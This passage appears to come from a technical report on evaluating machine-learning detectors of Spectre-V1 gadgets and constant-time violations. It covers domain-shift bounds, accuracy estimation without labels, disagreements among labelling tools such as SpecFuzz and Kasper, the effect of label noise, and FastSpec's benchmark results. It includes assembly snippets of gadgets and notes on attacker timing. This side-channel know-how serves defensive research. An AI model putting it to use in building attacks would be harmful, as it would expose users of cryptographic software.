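ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

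λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)]

The first term is the error on the synthetic corpus. The distance in the second term measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers from H can change between source and target. The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier from H can achieve on source and target.

The proof compares h with that best shared classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the distance. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

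The bound is more useful for understanding the problem than for calculating an error rate. With a source error of 1% and a distance of 1.8, its upper limit on the target error is at least 91%. The proxy A-distance can be smaller than the distance in the theorem, so using it could make the limit too low. The omitted allowance for finite samples can also exceed 1, the maximum possible error rate. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and 100,000 unlabelled examples from each domain, it is about 2.5 at 95% confidence.

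Even a tight bound on the error rate would reveal little about recall. In the earlier example of a library with 50 gadgets among 100,000 windows, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.05%.

An older experiment shows how loosely distance and error are connected. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, trained a program on financial news to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They used three representations of the text:

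| Representation | Training loss | Proxy A-distance | Error on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| learned shared features | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The last two have almost the same distance, but the random projection has more than twice the error. It made the two kinds of text look alike by discarding information that the task needed. A researcher could have spotted this problem from the projection's high training loss, without target labels.

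The unlabelled windows give no such warning when λ is large. The window from earlier that looks like a Spectre gadget is vulnerable in 98% of its copies in the corpus but only 8% of its copies in the library. Suppose it makes up 10% of the windows on both sides and everything else is identical. The distance is then zero. A classifier that flags this window is wrong on 2% of its copies in the corpus and 92% in the library, and one that doesn't is wrong on 98% and 8%. Flagging it is the better choice, and adds 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.92) = 0.094 to λ. If the library's copies were also 98% vulnerable, it would add only 0.004. The unlabelled windows are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish a λ of 0.094 from one of 0.004.

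Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this. To estimate λ, you need to know how well a classifier can do on the target, and if you had enough target labels to find that out, you wouldn't need to rely on the source. They treated λ as negligible in their experiments on product reviews, which is reasonable because "excellent" is praise in reviews of both books and frying pans. The assumption is riskier for assembly, as the earlier `test ecx, ecx` example showed.

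*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even under pure covariate shift, learning can fail if the source and target inputs are too different or if no classifier does well on both domains. It also shows that density-ratio weighting can help on one task and do serious damage on another, even when the two tasks can't be told apart without target labels.

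### Embedding distance and errors on real C and C++ code

Checking whether distance predicts errors requires labelled test code, which one study had. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) used real C and C++ functions, as source code rather than assembly, for both training and testing. It therefore covers differences between real projects and periods, not the shift from synthetic to real code.

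The study used 8,065 pairs of functions from the datasets PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which differ only by the repair, so a detector gains nothing from recognizing a project's style. For long functions, the model received only the changed lines and the code around them, a considerable help that wouldn't be available in a real scan.

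The main detector was CodeBERT, a language model for code, which they fine-tuned on the pairs. To measure how familiar a function was, they took its vector from the third of the model's twelve layers and "whitened" it, rescaling the vectors so that a few dominant directions don't determine every distance. The distance is then

d(x) = 1 − (cosine similarity between x and the nearest training example)

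Distances computed with the unmodified CodeBERT best separated unfamiliar functions from familiar ones. A random unfamiliar function was farther from the training data than a random familiar one about 74% of the time (a mean AUC of 0.739). The raw vectors reached 0.710, and a method that treats all the training data as one cluster reached 0.547. The 0.739 is the best result from a large grid of settings, so it may be somewhat too high.

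Accuracy fell with distance. When the researchers sorted the test functions by distance in the fine-tuned model and divided them into ten equal groups, accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, which is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate on patched functions rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. But distance predicted errors on individual functions poorly, ranking a wrong prediction above a correct one only 59% of the time. This figure dropped to 56% when the researchers used distances from the unmodified CodeBERT to predict errors by a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

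The test set had 845 pairs, which the researchers divided by type of shift. A "fix pattern" here is a cluster of similar code changes:

| Test pairs | Number | Mean distance | Both functions classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in distribution | about 398 | about 0.49 | 39.5% |
| known flaw type, new fix pattern | about 178 | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| unseen projects | about 148 | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
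| flaws disclosed in 2024 | about 121 | 0.705 | 19.8% |

Even in distribution, the detector classified both functions correctly in only 39.5% of pairs, while guessing independently would achieve 25%. On the 2024 flaws, it classified both correctly in 19.8% of pairs, and its accuracy of 57.4% implies that it got both wrong in only about 5%. In the other 75%, it gave both functions the same label. The detector therefore mostly failed to notice the repair, but it rarely got the two versions the wrong way round. Ievtushenko and colleagues overstate this failure when they conclude from the lower figures under shift that the models systematically misclassify the repair.

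The 2024 flaws were the farthest from the training data, yet accuracy was lower on unseen projects, at 51.7%. With these sample sizes, the gap in accuracy is about 1.8 standard errors, so the order could be due to chance. The paper reports that the 2024 flaws had the highest miss rate, 45.5%, but the miss rate for unseen projects works out to about 46% from its own figures.

The differences between types of flaw are much clearer:

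| Flaw | Test functions | Mean distance | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| out-of-bounds write | 234 | 0.546 | 72.2% |
| buffer copy without a size check | 82 | 0.595 | 67.1% |
| out-of-bounds read | 290 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| null pointer dereference | 290 | 0.659 | 60.0% |
| general buffer errors | 500 | 0.566 | 59.6% |
| double free | 106 | 0.655 | 55.7% |
| use after free | 240 | 0.566 | 54.2% |

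Out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free errors are about equally far from the training data, but the accuracies differ by 18 percentage points. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the gap, as there were 1,636 for use after free. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that a short snippet often shows an out-of-bounds write directly, while a use-after-free error depends on what happened to the memory elsewhere. If so, Spectre gadgets and constant-time violations should be among the harder flaws for a window classifier, because they often depend on facts outside the window. The study covers only memory and resource errors, so it doesn't test this.

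Patched functions near vulnerable training examples were especially likely to cause false alarms. The false-positive rate was 58.8% for the tenth of patched functions closest to vulnerable code and 9.4% for the tenth farthest from it. A Spectre gadget repaired with a single `lfence` could also cause a false alarm, because almost everything else about it still matches the gadgets in the training set.

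### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate the accuracy itself without target labels. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC. For a detector with two classes, the confidence in a prediction is the larger of s(x) and 1 − s(x). ATC uses held-out source data to find a confidence threshold τ (separate from the alarm threshold) such that

share of source examples with confidence below τ = error rate on the source

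The method sets a confidence threshold τ so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the error rate on those examples. It then estimates the error rate on the target as the share of target examples below τ. Suppose a detector gets 200 of 10,000 held-out corpus windows wrong, and its 200 least confident predictions are those below 0.91. Then τ = 0.91, and if 7,000 of 100,000 library windows fall below it, the estimated error rate in the library is 7%. The low-confidence predictions don't have to be the wrong ones, but their number must match the number of errors in both the source and the target.

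Other methods also estimate accuracy from the unlabelled code. One uses the detector's average confidence as the estimate. Another takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. A third trains two detectors on the same training data with different random starting points and uses their rate of disagreement on the unlabelled code as the error estimate. This third method would be risky with a synthetic corpus, because both detectors can learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answers.

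In tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were usually within six percentage points of the true accuracy, and better than the alternatives. They were much worse when the target contained new subgroups of the known classes, such as kinds of animal that were missing from the training data. With ATC's best-performing settings, the average error on these tests ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across datasets. A library full of AES rounds and carry chains resembles this harder case if the training corpus lacks such code, because the code is then a new subgroup of the "safe" class. Nobody appears to have tested ATC on assembly.

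Garg and colleagues prove that no method, including ATC, can estimate target accuracy correctly in every case without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. For example, the table-lookup window from the first section makes up 10% of a half-vulnerable corpus, where it is vulnerable 95% of the time. Suppose it makes up 1.18% of a library. If covariate shift caused the drop, the window is still vulnerable 95% of the time, and a detector that flags it is wrong in 5% of cases. If label shift caused it, because only 1% of the library's windows are vulnerable, the window is vulnerable 16% of the time, and the same detector is wrong in 84% of cases. The detector's confidence is the same either way, so ATC returns the same estimate.

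ATC can also fail in less extreme ways. In a simplified model with one genuine clue and one misleading one, Garg and colleagues show that ATC estimates the classifier's accuracy well when only the misleading clue becomes less reliable, but overestimates it when examples with a strong genuine clue disappear from the target. The same overestimate could easily occur in a library where the real gadgets are less obvious than Kocher's examples.

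Gadgets are rare in libraries, so there is a simpler way to estimate the false-positive rate of a library scan. Suppose a detector raises 2,048 alarms on 100,000 windows, and you assume that at most 50 of the windows are gadgets. At least 1,998 alarms must then be false, so the false-positive rate is between 2.0% and 2.05%. This estimate needs only an upper limit on the number of gadgets, without labels or any assumption about the type of shift.

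There is no similar shortcut for recall. The detector would raise 2,048 alarms if it found 49 of 50 gadgets and 1,999 if it found none. That difference is too small to notice without knowing the exact number of false alarms, and counting those requires labelling real code.

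## Getting labels for real library code

Counting a detector's errors on a library requires first deciding which functions are vulnerable. Researchers disagree widely about this for Spectre gadgets in OpenSSL. Four teams have published gadget counts from the same tool, SpecFuzz, and the counts range from 55 to 1,750.

### Five sources of labels

| Source | Main cost | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
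| another tool's reports | hours of computing per program | The labels copy the tool's definition of the flaw and its blind spots. |
| expert review | expert time for every function | Reviewers usually read only what a tool has flagged. |
| known vulnerabilities and their patches | little, once someone has found and fixed the flaw | Flaws that are easy to find dominate, and unpatched code may still be vulnerable. |
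| gadgets inserted into real programs | some engineering | The vulnerable code is artificial. |
| working exploits | attack code for every gadget | A failed attack doesn't prove that the code is safe. |

The absence of a patch is poor evidence that code is safe. Linux kernel developers protect the code paths they assume to be dangerous, but when Johannesmeyer, Koschel and colleagues searched the kernel in *KASPER*, their tool still reported 1,379 unprotected gadgets. If those reports are right, a benchmark that labels all unpatched code as safe would mislabel all 1,379.

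A working exploit leaves little doubt that code is vulnerable. But an attack that fails on one processor may succeed on another, or after different preparation. Johannesmeyer and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every gadget against all these possibilities, and they present a working exploit for only one of their gadgets.

Expert review can estimate what a tool misses, but only if the experts also read code that no tool has flagged. Suppose they read 300 such functions, chosen at random, and find no gadgets. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unflagged functions with gadgets is then about 1%, so a library with 10,000 unflagged functions could still have about 100 that contain gadgets. At half an hour per function, the review takes 150 hours.

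### How five tools define a gadget

SpecFuzz, SpecTaint, Kasper and Teapot all run a program on many inputs, force it down the wrong side of each branch for a limited number of instructions, and then undo the effects. They differ in what they report. Take the usual gadget:

```
      cmp    rcx, [size]
      jae    done
      movzx  eax, byte [r8+rcx]   ; first read
      shl    eax, 9
      movzx  eax, byte [r9+rax]   ; second read
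```

SpecFuzz reports the first read if it goes out of bounds during a test. It doesn't check whether an attacker controls `rcx` or whether a second read follows.

*SpecTaint*, by Qi, Feng and colleagues, tracks the program's input instead and doesn't check bounds. It reports a gadget if the address of the first read depends on the input and the address of the second depends on the value the first one loaded. It also reports speculative writes to addresses that depend on the input.

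For data that comes directly from an attacker, Kasper requires both that the attacker control the address and that the read be out of bounds or touch memory the program has already freed. Kasper detects three ways the loaded value can leak. The second read can leave a trace in the cache, a branch that depends on the value can affect a program on the same core, or the value can leak from buffers inside the processor as soon as it arrives. Kasper also covers data that an attacker plants in memory indirectly.

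*Teapot* (Lin, Wang and Sasaki, 2025) applies Kasper's rules to binaries. Without source code, it can't detect where a global array ends, so it misses gadgets that read past the end of one.

*GadgetMeter* (Ling, Liang and colleagues, 2025) relies on SpecFuzz or Kasper to find gadgets, then estimates whether the leak can happen before the processor detects its wrong prediction.

Small changes to the example are enough to make the first three tools disagree. The table follows their published rules and leaves out Kasper's indirect data:

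| Version of the example | SpecFuzz | SpecTaint | Kasper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attacker controls `rcx` | gadget | gadget | gadget |
| `rcx` is always 1,000, past the end of the table | gadget | no | no |
| a mask keeps the attacker's `rcx` inside the table | no | gadget | no |
| attacker controls `rcx`, but there is no second read | gadget | no | gadget |

The last row also depends on the processor, because newer ones largely prevent leaks from internal buffers. For another kind of leak, where two programs compete for the same part of a core, Nazari, Omidi and colleagues, in *SpecScope* (2024), measure which instructions slow each other down on a given processor and use the results to decide which branches are gadgets. The same function can therefore have different labels on machines with different processors.

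### Disagreements on real programs

Johannesmeyer and colleagues compared the rules by running `ls`, the command that lists files, on the Linux kernel. SpecFuzz and SpecTaint don't support the kernel, so the team reimplemented both. SpecFuzz's rule produced 662 reports of cache leaks and SpecTaint's produced 688, and by the team's count 99% of each were wrong. Kasper, restricted to direct input, produced eight reports, of which 25% were wrong. The team attributes the older tools' errors to checking for one feature of the textbook gadget instead of modelling each step of an attack.

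These percentages are based on very few gadgets. If a quarter of Kasper's eight reports were wrong, six were right, so the 33% miss rate reported for SpecFuzz amounts to two gadgets. A report counted as correct if it met Kasper's own conditions, which gives Kasper an advantage.

What counts as a miss for SpecFuzz also depends on what the benchmark labels. In one of the examples that Johannesmeyer and colleagues say it can't detect, the second read stays in bounds. SpecFuzz would still report the first read, so the miss wouldn't change the label in a benchmark that labels whole functions.

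The published counts for OpenSSL vary even more:

| Tool | Who ran it | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpecFuzz | its developers | 589 |
| SpecFuzz | Qi and colleagues | 55 |
| SpecFuzz | Lin and colleagues | 790 |
| SpecFuzz | Ling and colleagues | 1,750 |
| SpecTaint | Qi and colleagues | 16 |
| Teapot | Lin and colleagues | 370 |

Some of this is due to computing power. Qi and colleagues ran SpecFuzz for ten hours on a single thread, while Lin and colleagues ran it for 24 hours on eight threads of a large server. Counting methods also differ. Ling and colleagues count pairs of a mispredicted branch and a bad memory access, so they may count the same access several times.

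Qi and colleagues also reviewed the reports by hand. In OpenSSL, they judged 2 of SpecFuzz's 55 reports and 6 of SpecTaint's 16 to be exploitable. Across all six programs they tested, the counts were 13 of 418 for SpecFuzz and 23 of 57 for SpecTaint. If this review is right, a detector that matched SpecFuzz perfectly would be wrong about most of the functions it flagged.

However, SpecTaint's shorter list isn't necessarily better. SpecTaint runs the whole system in an emulator, which is slow, so it simulates a wrong prediction at each branch at most five times. Teapot builds its checks into the binary and ran 22 to 28 times faster on the two programs where Lin and colleagues could compare the tools. In the compression program Brotli, Teapot reported 287 gadgets of the type closest to SpecTaint's definition, while SpecTaint had reported 17. Lin and colleagues found that most of the 287 lie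 behind several nested branches, which SpecTaint stops exploring too early.

On the other four programs, Teapot reported fewer gadgets of this type than SpecTaint. In OpenSSL, Teapot reported 12 and SpecTaint reported 16, but these totals don't show whether the two tools flagged the same code.

Labels also depend on the build. SpecFuzz and Kasper insert their checks while LLVM compiles the source, so their labels describe that build. Lin and colleagues show a `switch` statement that GCC turns into a series of branches and Clang into a table of jump addresses. Only the version with branches can contain a Spectre-V1 gadget. If the labels come from a Clang build and the classifier runs on a GCC build of the same source, the labels may be wrong.

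### Gadgets that are too slow to leak

A Spectre gadget works only if the processor completes the leak before it finishes evaluating the branch. In the standard example, an attacker can delay the branch by removing the array length from the cache. But if the code compares `rcx` with a constant such as 16, there is no array length to remove. The comparison finishes soon after `rcx` arrives, while the two reads, which also need `rcx`, take longer. Ling and colleagues attacked several small gadgets of this sort. Those in which the branch finished first leaked in fewer than 0.51% of attempts, while the others leaked in more than 99.8%.

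GadgetMeter first works out which delays would help an attacker most, then measures the gadget on a real processor under those delays. If S is the time until the branch resolves and D is the time the leak needs, then

score = 10 × P(S > D)

A score of 10 means that the leak won in every measurement. Ling and colleagues applied this to 2,932 SpecFuzz reports from six programs and judged 471 (16%) unexploitable.

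Of the 1,750 reports for OpenSSL, 261 scored below 1, 236 scored the full 10, and the other 1,253 fell in between. A benchmark builder who wants yes-or-no labels has to pick a cutoff. Counting every score of at least 1 as vulnerable gives 1,489 gadgets, while a cutoff of 5 gives 481 and a cutoff of 10 gives 236.

"Unexploitable" is also too strong a word. Ling and colleagues say that these gadgets scored 0, but they seem to have rounded down. They list individual scores for only one program, LibYAML, and the nine gadgets in its zero column scored between 0.05 and 0.75. A score of 0.75 means that the leak won 7.5% of the measured races. If attempts were independent, an attacker with those odds would have a 90% chance of winning at least once in 30 tries. Ling and colleagues also rated one of the nine as mildly exploitable in their manual analysis.

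The verdict holds only for the Intel server processors tested and for an attacker who can evict data from the cache or keep the division unit busy. When the attacker could also slow down multiplication, two more OpenSSL gadgets became exploitable.

Timing can overturn an expert's label. Qi and colleagues presented a gadget in Brotli as exploitable because an attacker could remove the length from the cache. Simplified, the code does this:

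```
      cmp    rcx, [rdi]           ; length of the table
      jae    done
      mov    r8, [rdi+8]          ; address of the table
      movzx  eax, byte [r8+rcx]   ; out-of-bounds read
```

The length and the table's address are adjacent in memory and share a cache line. Evicting one from the cache also evicts the other, so the attacker delays the leak along with the branch. Ling and colleagues confirmed that the attack failed in practice. FastSpec's tokens would not show that the two values share a line, because `[rdi+8]` looks the same as `[rdi+800]`, which would be on a different line.

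### Inserting known gadgets

Qi and colleagues avoided some of these arguments by inserting gadgets into real programs. They traced input bytes through six programs to find places where an attacker could supply a value that stayed almost unchanged and didn't decide which path the program took. At each of 52 such places, ten of them in OpenSSL, they inserted one of Kocher's 15 examples and made the input control its index.

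Inserting gadgets into library code makes their number and locations known, provided that the compiler preserves the leak, so recall is easy to measure. SpecTaint found 47 of the 52 inserted gadgets, and the test inputs never reached the other five.

Even this recall depends partly on how long the tool ran. Of the 33 gadgets in four of the programs, SpecFuzz found 18 when Qi and colleagues ran it and 31 when Lin and colleagues did. Teapot also found 31, and the tests couldn't reach the code containing the other two.

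Precision is much less certain, because the benchmark counts every report that isn't an inserted gadget as false. In OpenSSL, SpecTaint found all ten inserted gadgets and made 16 other reports, for a precision of 38%. But those 16 include the six that Qi and colleagues judged exploitable when they reviewed the original program. Counting those six as correct raises the precision to 62%.

Lin and colleagues avoided this by configuring Teapot to treat only the variable used by the inserted gadgets as attacker-controlled. Teapot then raised no false alarms, but in a real scan it would have to treat all input as potentially attacker-controlled.

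The inserted code may also be easier to recognize than a real gadget. Each inserted gadget is a compact check followed immediately by its reads, and it has no purpose in the surrounding program. In Brotli's own gadget, the check is in one function and the reads are in another. Inserting C code also leaves out hand-written assembly.

This benchmark is even less suitable for FastSpec because Kocher's 15 examples are also seeds of FastSpec's training set, so they can't test it on unfamiliar gadgets. A fairer test would insert gadgets from outside the training set, along with a repaired copy of each as a safe example.

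### Labelling constant-time violations

Constant-time violations are easier to define because the rule doesn't involve a race inside the processor. Someone still has to mark which inputs are secret before a tool can analyse or test the code.

A sound analysis covers every input and every path. If it finds no violation, the code has none, as long as the secrets are marked correctly and the analysis models the right kinds of leak. But it can raise false alarms, because it must assume the worst whenever it can't work out what a pointer points to.

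Testing runs the code with different secrets and compares the branches and memory addresses, as Schneider and colleagues did in their emulator. A difference demonstrates a violation, unless the routine deliberately mixes in random values. The absence of a difference proves much less. Consider a routine that treats some keys specially:

```
      cmp   byte [rsi+31], 0    ; is the key's last byte zero? (secret)
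      je    short_key
```

The code takes the jump for one random key in 256. A tester who tries 100 random keys has a 68% chance of seeing the same path every time and labelling the code safe. With 1,000 keys, the chance falls to 2%. A tool that tracks the secret through the program would catch this branch in a single run, because it detects that the jump depends on a key byte. But it would miss violations in code that the run never executes.

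You could therefore take the "safe" labels from sound analysis and the "vulnerable" labels from testing, and leave out everything else. Both labels would be fairly reliable, but the functions left out would be the ones that are hard for the tools to analyze. A detector may also be less accurate on those functions, so its score on the rest could overstate its accuracy on the whole library.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection in Cryptographic Libraries* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) classified 34 detection frameworks and tested five of them on the same cryptographic routines and on reproductions of published vulnerabilities. The tools missed vulnerabilities mainly because they lacked support for vector instructions, lost track of secrets that affect a value only through a branch, and couldn't handle secrets that a routine generates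 internally. Vector instructions are also one of the main differences between library code and a synthetic corpus, so the labels are likely to be least reliable where the covariate shift is largest.

*CT-LLVM* (Zhang and Barthe, 2025) is a sound analysis implemented as an LLVM plugin. It ran automatically on nine cryptographic libraries but could soundly analyse only a minority of their functions. It also reads LLVM's intermediate code instead of the final assembly. The late compiler pass that turned BearSSL's `cmov` into a jump runs after that stage, and hand-written assembly is never represented in the intermediate code.

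### How wrong labels change the scores

Suppose a library has 10,000 functions, 60 of which contain gadgets. A detector flags 100 functions, of which 54 contain gadgets and 46 are safe. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 54%.

The tester doesn't know this and takes the labels from a tool that finds only 40 of the 60 gadgets. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the detector's, 36 of the detector's 54 correct alarms match a label. The other 18 count as false alarms, although the detector was right and the tool was wrong. Measured precision drops to 36%. In general, if the tool raises no false alarms of its own,

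measured precision = true precision × the tool's recall

Real tools do raise false alarms. Suppose this one also flags 60 safe functions, six of which the detector flags too. The table adds a perfect detector, which flags exactly the 60 vulnerable functions:

| Labels | Detector: recall | Detector: precision | Perfect detector: recall | Perfect detector: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
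| correct | 90% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| the tool misses 20 gadgets | 90% | 36% | 100% | 67% |
| the tool also flags 60 safe functions | 42% | 42% | 40% | 67% |

In the last row, the perfect detector has lower recall than the flawed one because the flawed one makes some of the same mistakes as the tool. A detector that copied the tool would score 100% on both measures.

Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the tool and the detector both do well on simple gadgets, and the detector's 54 correct alarms include all 40 labelled gadgets and 14 of the 20 that the tool missed. Its measured recall is then 100%, although its true recall is 90%. This could easily happen with OpenSSL's AVX-512 routines, because SpecFuzz can't label any gadgets in them if the test machine doesn't support AVX-512. A detector trained on short C functions may well do badly on that code, but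 the gadgets it misses there won't lower its measured recall.

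## Testing on an external benchmark and reading the result

FastSpec tested its classifier on OpenSSL and on programs from the Phoronix Test Suite, a collection of performance benchmarks. On OpenSSL, the classifier agreed almost perfectly with SpecFuzz. On the chess program Crafty, the largest of the Phoronix programs, it did little better than picking functions at random.

### FastSpec on OpenSSL

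Tol and colleagues replaced the OpenSSL test in the first version of their paper before publishing the conference version in 2021. The original test covered 109 object files, the compiled pieces that a linker combines into a library. The replacement used OpenSSL 3's `speed` program, which times the library's cryptographic routines.

| | First version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 109 object files, 203,055 tokens | 4,242 functions, 3,220 of them in the test |
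| Labels | none | from SpecFuzz: 720 vulnerable, 2,500 safe |
| Window | 50 tokens | 80 tokens |
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Result | 379 potential gadgets | AUC 0.998, recall 98%, false-positive rate 0.04% |
| Number of windows | not reported | not reported |
| Run time | about 17 minutes | not reported |
| Manual checks | none reported | none reported |

At these rates, FastSpec found about 706 of the 720 vulnerable functions in the final test and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 99.9%.

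That result is surprisingly good, because SpecFuzz runs the code, while FastSpec reads 80 tokens at a time and has no access to the value of an index. Their results differ on only about 15 of 3,220 functions. The result is also unexpected given FastSpec's training, which treated library code as practically free of gadgets. FastSpec raised only 110 false alarms on the held-out part of its own corpus, but here it flagged 22% of the functions. All but one of these alarms fell on functions that SpecFuzz had also flagged. A shorter window and a lower threshold would produce more alarms, but they don't explain this overlap.

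The explanation may lie in the 1,022 extracted functions that are in neither group. If SpecFuzz's tests never reached them, the scores cover only the part of OpenSSL that the tool could run. If the researchers left them out for another reason, the remaining functions may be easier to tell apart. Tol and colleagues have published their code, so someone could score all 4,242 functions and check the disagreements by hand.

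OpenSSL code may also have been in the training set. Tol and colleagues describe the safe examples only as disassembled Linux libraries, without a list, and OpenSSL is a standard library on Linux. Any OpenSSL function in the training set would have been labeled "safe". Overlap could therefore have lowered the false-positive rate, but it doesn't explain the high recall, because it would also have trained the classifier to miss OpenSSL's own gadgets.

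The threshold and the 80-token window both depended on the test data. This probably inflated the scores only a little, because there were 3,220 functions and only two settings to choose. But it means that the test doesn't show how well FastSpec would do on an unlabeled library. Tol and colleagues could have chosen the settings on half of the source files and reported the scores on the other half.

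### FastSpec on the Phoronix programs

The first version of the paper compares FastSpec with oo7 and Spectector on 14 Phoronix programs. Here are four of them:

| Program | Conditional branches | oo7 | Spectector | FastSpec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte | 363 | 116 in 7 minutes | 3 in 2 minutes | 70 in 14 seconds |
| Xsbench | 153 | 8 in 33 minutes | 0 in 4 minutes | 19 in 7 seconds |
| Clomp | 1,464 | 0 in 17.5 hours | 18 in 2.8 hours | 30 in 35 seconds |
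| Crafty | 10,796 | 342, stopped after 10 days | 73 in 18 hours | 798 in 5 minutes |

The speed advantage is real. oo7 and Spectector follow both sides of each branch, so their run time can explode in programs with many branches, while FastSpec's grows in proportion to the length of the code. Tol and colleagues report that FastSpec was on average 455 times faster than oo7 and 75 times faster than Spectector. Crafty and Clomp dominate those averages. By the times in the same table, the median program ran about 100 times faster than with oo7 and about 30 times faster than with Spectector. (For Spectector on Crafty, the text and the conference slides say two days instead of 18 hours.)

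The detection counts are much less useful. Spectector counts vulnerable functions, while the other two tools count gadgets. Without labels, a tool that reports more detections may also be producing more false positives.

The final version adds SpecFuzz labels and reuses the 0.48 threshold from OpenSSL, so this test is cleaner than the OpenSSL one. SpecFuzz flagged 82 functions in total. FastSpec's precision averaged 0.74 across the programs, but this average gives a program with two or three vulnerable functions as much weight as Crafty, which has 44. Pooling all the functions lowers the precision to about 0.36.

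FastSpec flagged about 152 of Crafty's 207 functions with a precision of 23%, only slightly above the 21% expected from picking functions at random. Its recall was 80%, but picking 152 functions at random would find 73% of the vulnerable ones on average. Because only 44 functions are vulnerable, the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 65% to 90%, so its small advantage over random selection could be luck.

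### FastSpec as a first filter

In the first version of their paper, Tol and colleagues already suggest passing FastSpec's alarms to slower rule-based tools, which can check whether an attacker controls the input. This is sensible because a second tool can throw out false alarms. FastSpec's precision then matters less than the share of the code it passes on and the share of gadgets it misses.

| | Functions passed to the slow tool | Vulnerable functions lost |
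| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSSL | 707 of 3,220 (22%) | 14 of 720 (2%) |
| Crafty | 152 of 207 (73%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |

The filter works very well on OpenSSL, where it lets Spectector skip more than three quarters of the functions and misses very few vulnerable ones. On Crafty, it saves about a quarter of the work and misses a fifth of the vulnerable functions. If Spectector's 18 hours were spread evenly over the functions, it would still need about 13 hours with the filter.

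A lower threshold is usually better for a filter, since the second tool can't find a gadget that the filter has dropped. But on Crafty, FastSpec already passes on most of the program, so there is little room to lower it. Before using FastSpec as a filter on another library, it helps to measure how much of that library it passes on, which takes minutes and needs no labels. A filter that flags 73% of the functions isn't very useful.

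### What an AUC of 0.998 means

The OpenSSL test had 720 vulnerable functions and 2,500 safe ones, which make 1.8 million pairs of one vulnerable and one safe function. An AUC of 0.998 means that FastSpec scored the safe function higher in about 3,600 of those pairs, an average of five for each vulnerable function.

The ranking was more uneven than that average shows. Only one safe function reached the threshold, so the 706 vulnerable functions above it can account for at most 706 of the wrong pairs. The rest must come from the 14 vulnerable functions that FastSpec missed. On average, each of those 14 scored below roughly 200 safe functions, so a threshold low enough to catch all of them would have produced at least that many false alarms.

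In a library where gadgets are rare, the same AUC can leave many non-gadgets to review. The earlier example had 50 gadgets and 99,950 non-gadgets among 100,000 windows. With an AUC of 0.998, about 200 non-gadgets (0.002 × 99,950) would rank above a gadget on average. This is only an illustration, because Tol and colleagues measured the AUC on functions, not windows, and 22% of the functions in their test set were vulnerable.

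The effort needed to find the gadgets depends on where those 200 are. Here are two detectors with the same AUC:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 200 non-gadgets, then all 50 gadgets | 49 gadgets, then 10,000 non-gadgets, then the last gadget |
| Wrong pairs | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Gadgets among the first 100 windows | 0 | 49 |
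| Average precision | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision at each gadget as you read down the list, and it's close to the area under the precision-recall curve. Someone with time to check 100 windows would find nothing with detector A and almost everything with detector B.

*Validating the Validation* (2019) found the same effect in simulated drug searches where about 1% of the compounds were active. Two simulations had almost the same AUC, but one had a markedly larger area under the precision-recall curve. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that the AUC can mislead because the false-positive rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of negatives, so the rate can be low even when there are many false alarms.

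*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) defends the AUC against some of this criticism. The AUC means the same thing whatever the share of vulnerable examples, so it is useful for comparing test sets with different shares. The precision-recall curve may suit a particular use better, but that doesn't make the area under it the better measure for every rare-event problem.

Average precision also has a practical weakness. *Resolving power* (2023) warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare. Suppose a detector ranks a library's five gadgets first, giving an average precision of 1. If a single false alarm then moves to the top of the list, average precision drops to 0.71, while the AUC, with 99,950 non-gadgets, drops by only 0.00001.

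For a library scan, it's more informative to report how many gadgets are among the first 50, 100 or 500 alarms, along with the total number of known gadgets. Readers can then compare the effort of checking those alarms with the time they have.

### How much a few gadgets can show

Suppose a tester knows of 30 gadgets in a library and the detector finds all of them. Its recall in the test is 100%, but its true miss rate could be well above zero. If the true miss rate is u, the chance of finding all n gadgets is (1 − u)^n, provided that they are independent. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

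u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent gadgets, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that misses one gadget in eleven still has about a 6% chance of a perfect score on 30 independent gadgets. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, you'd need to test 299 independent gadgets with no misses.

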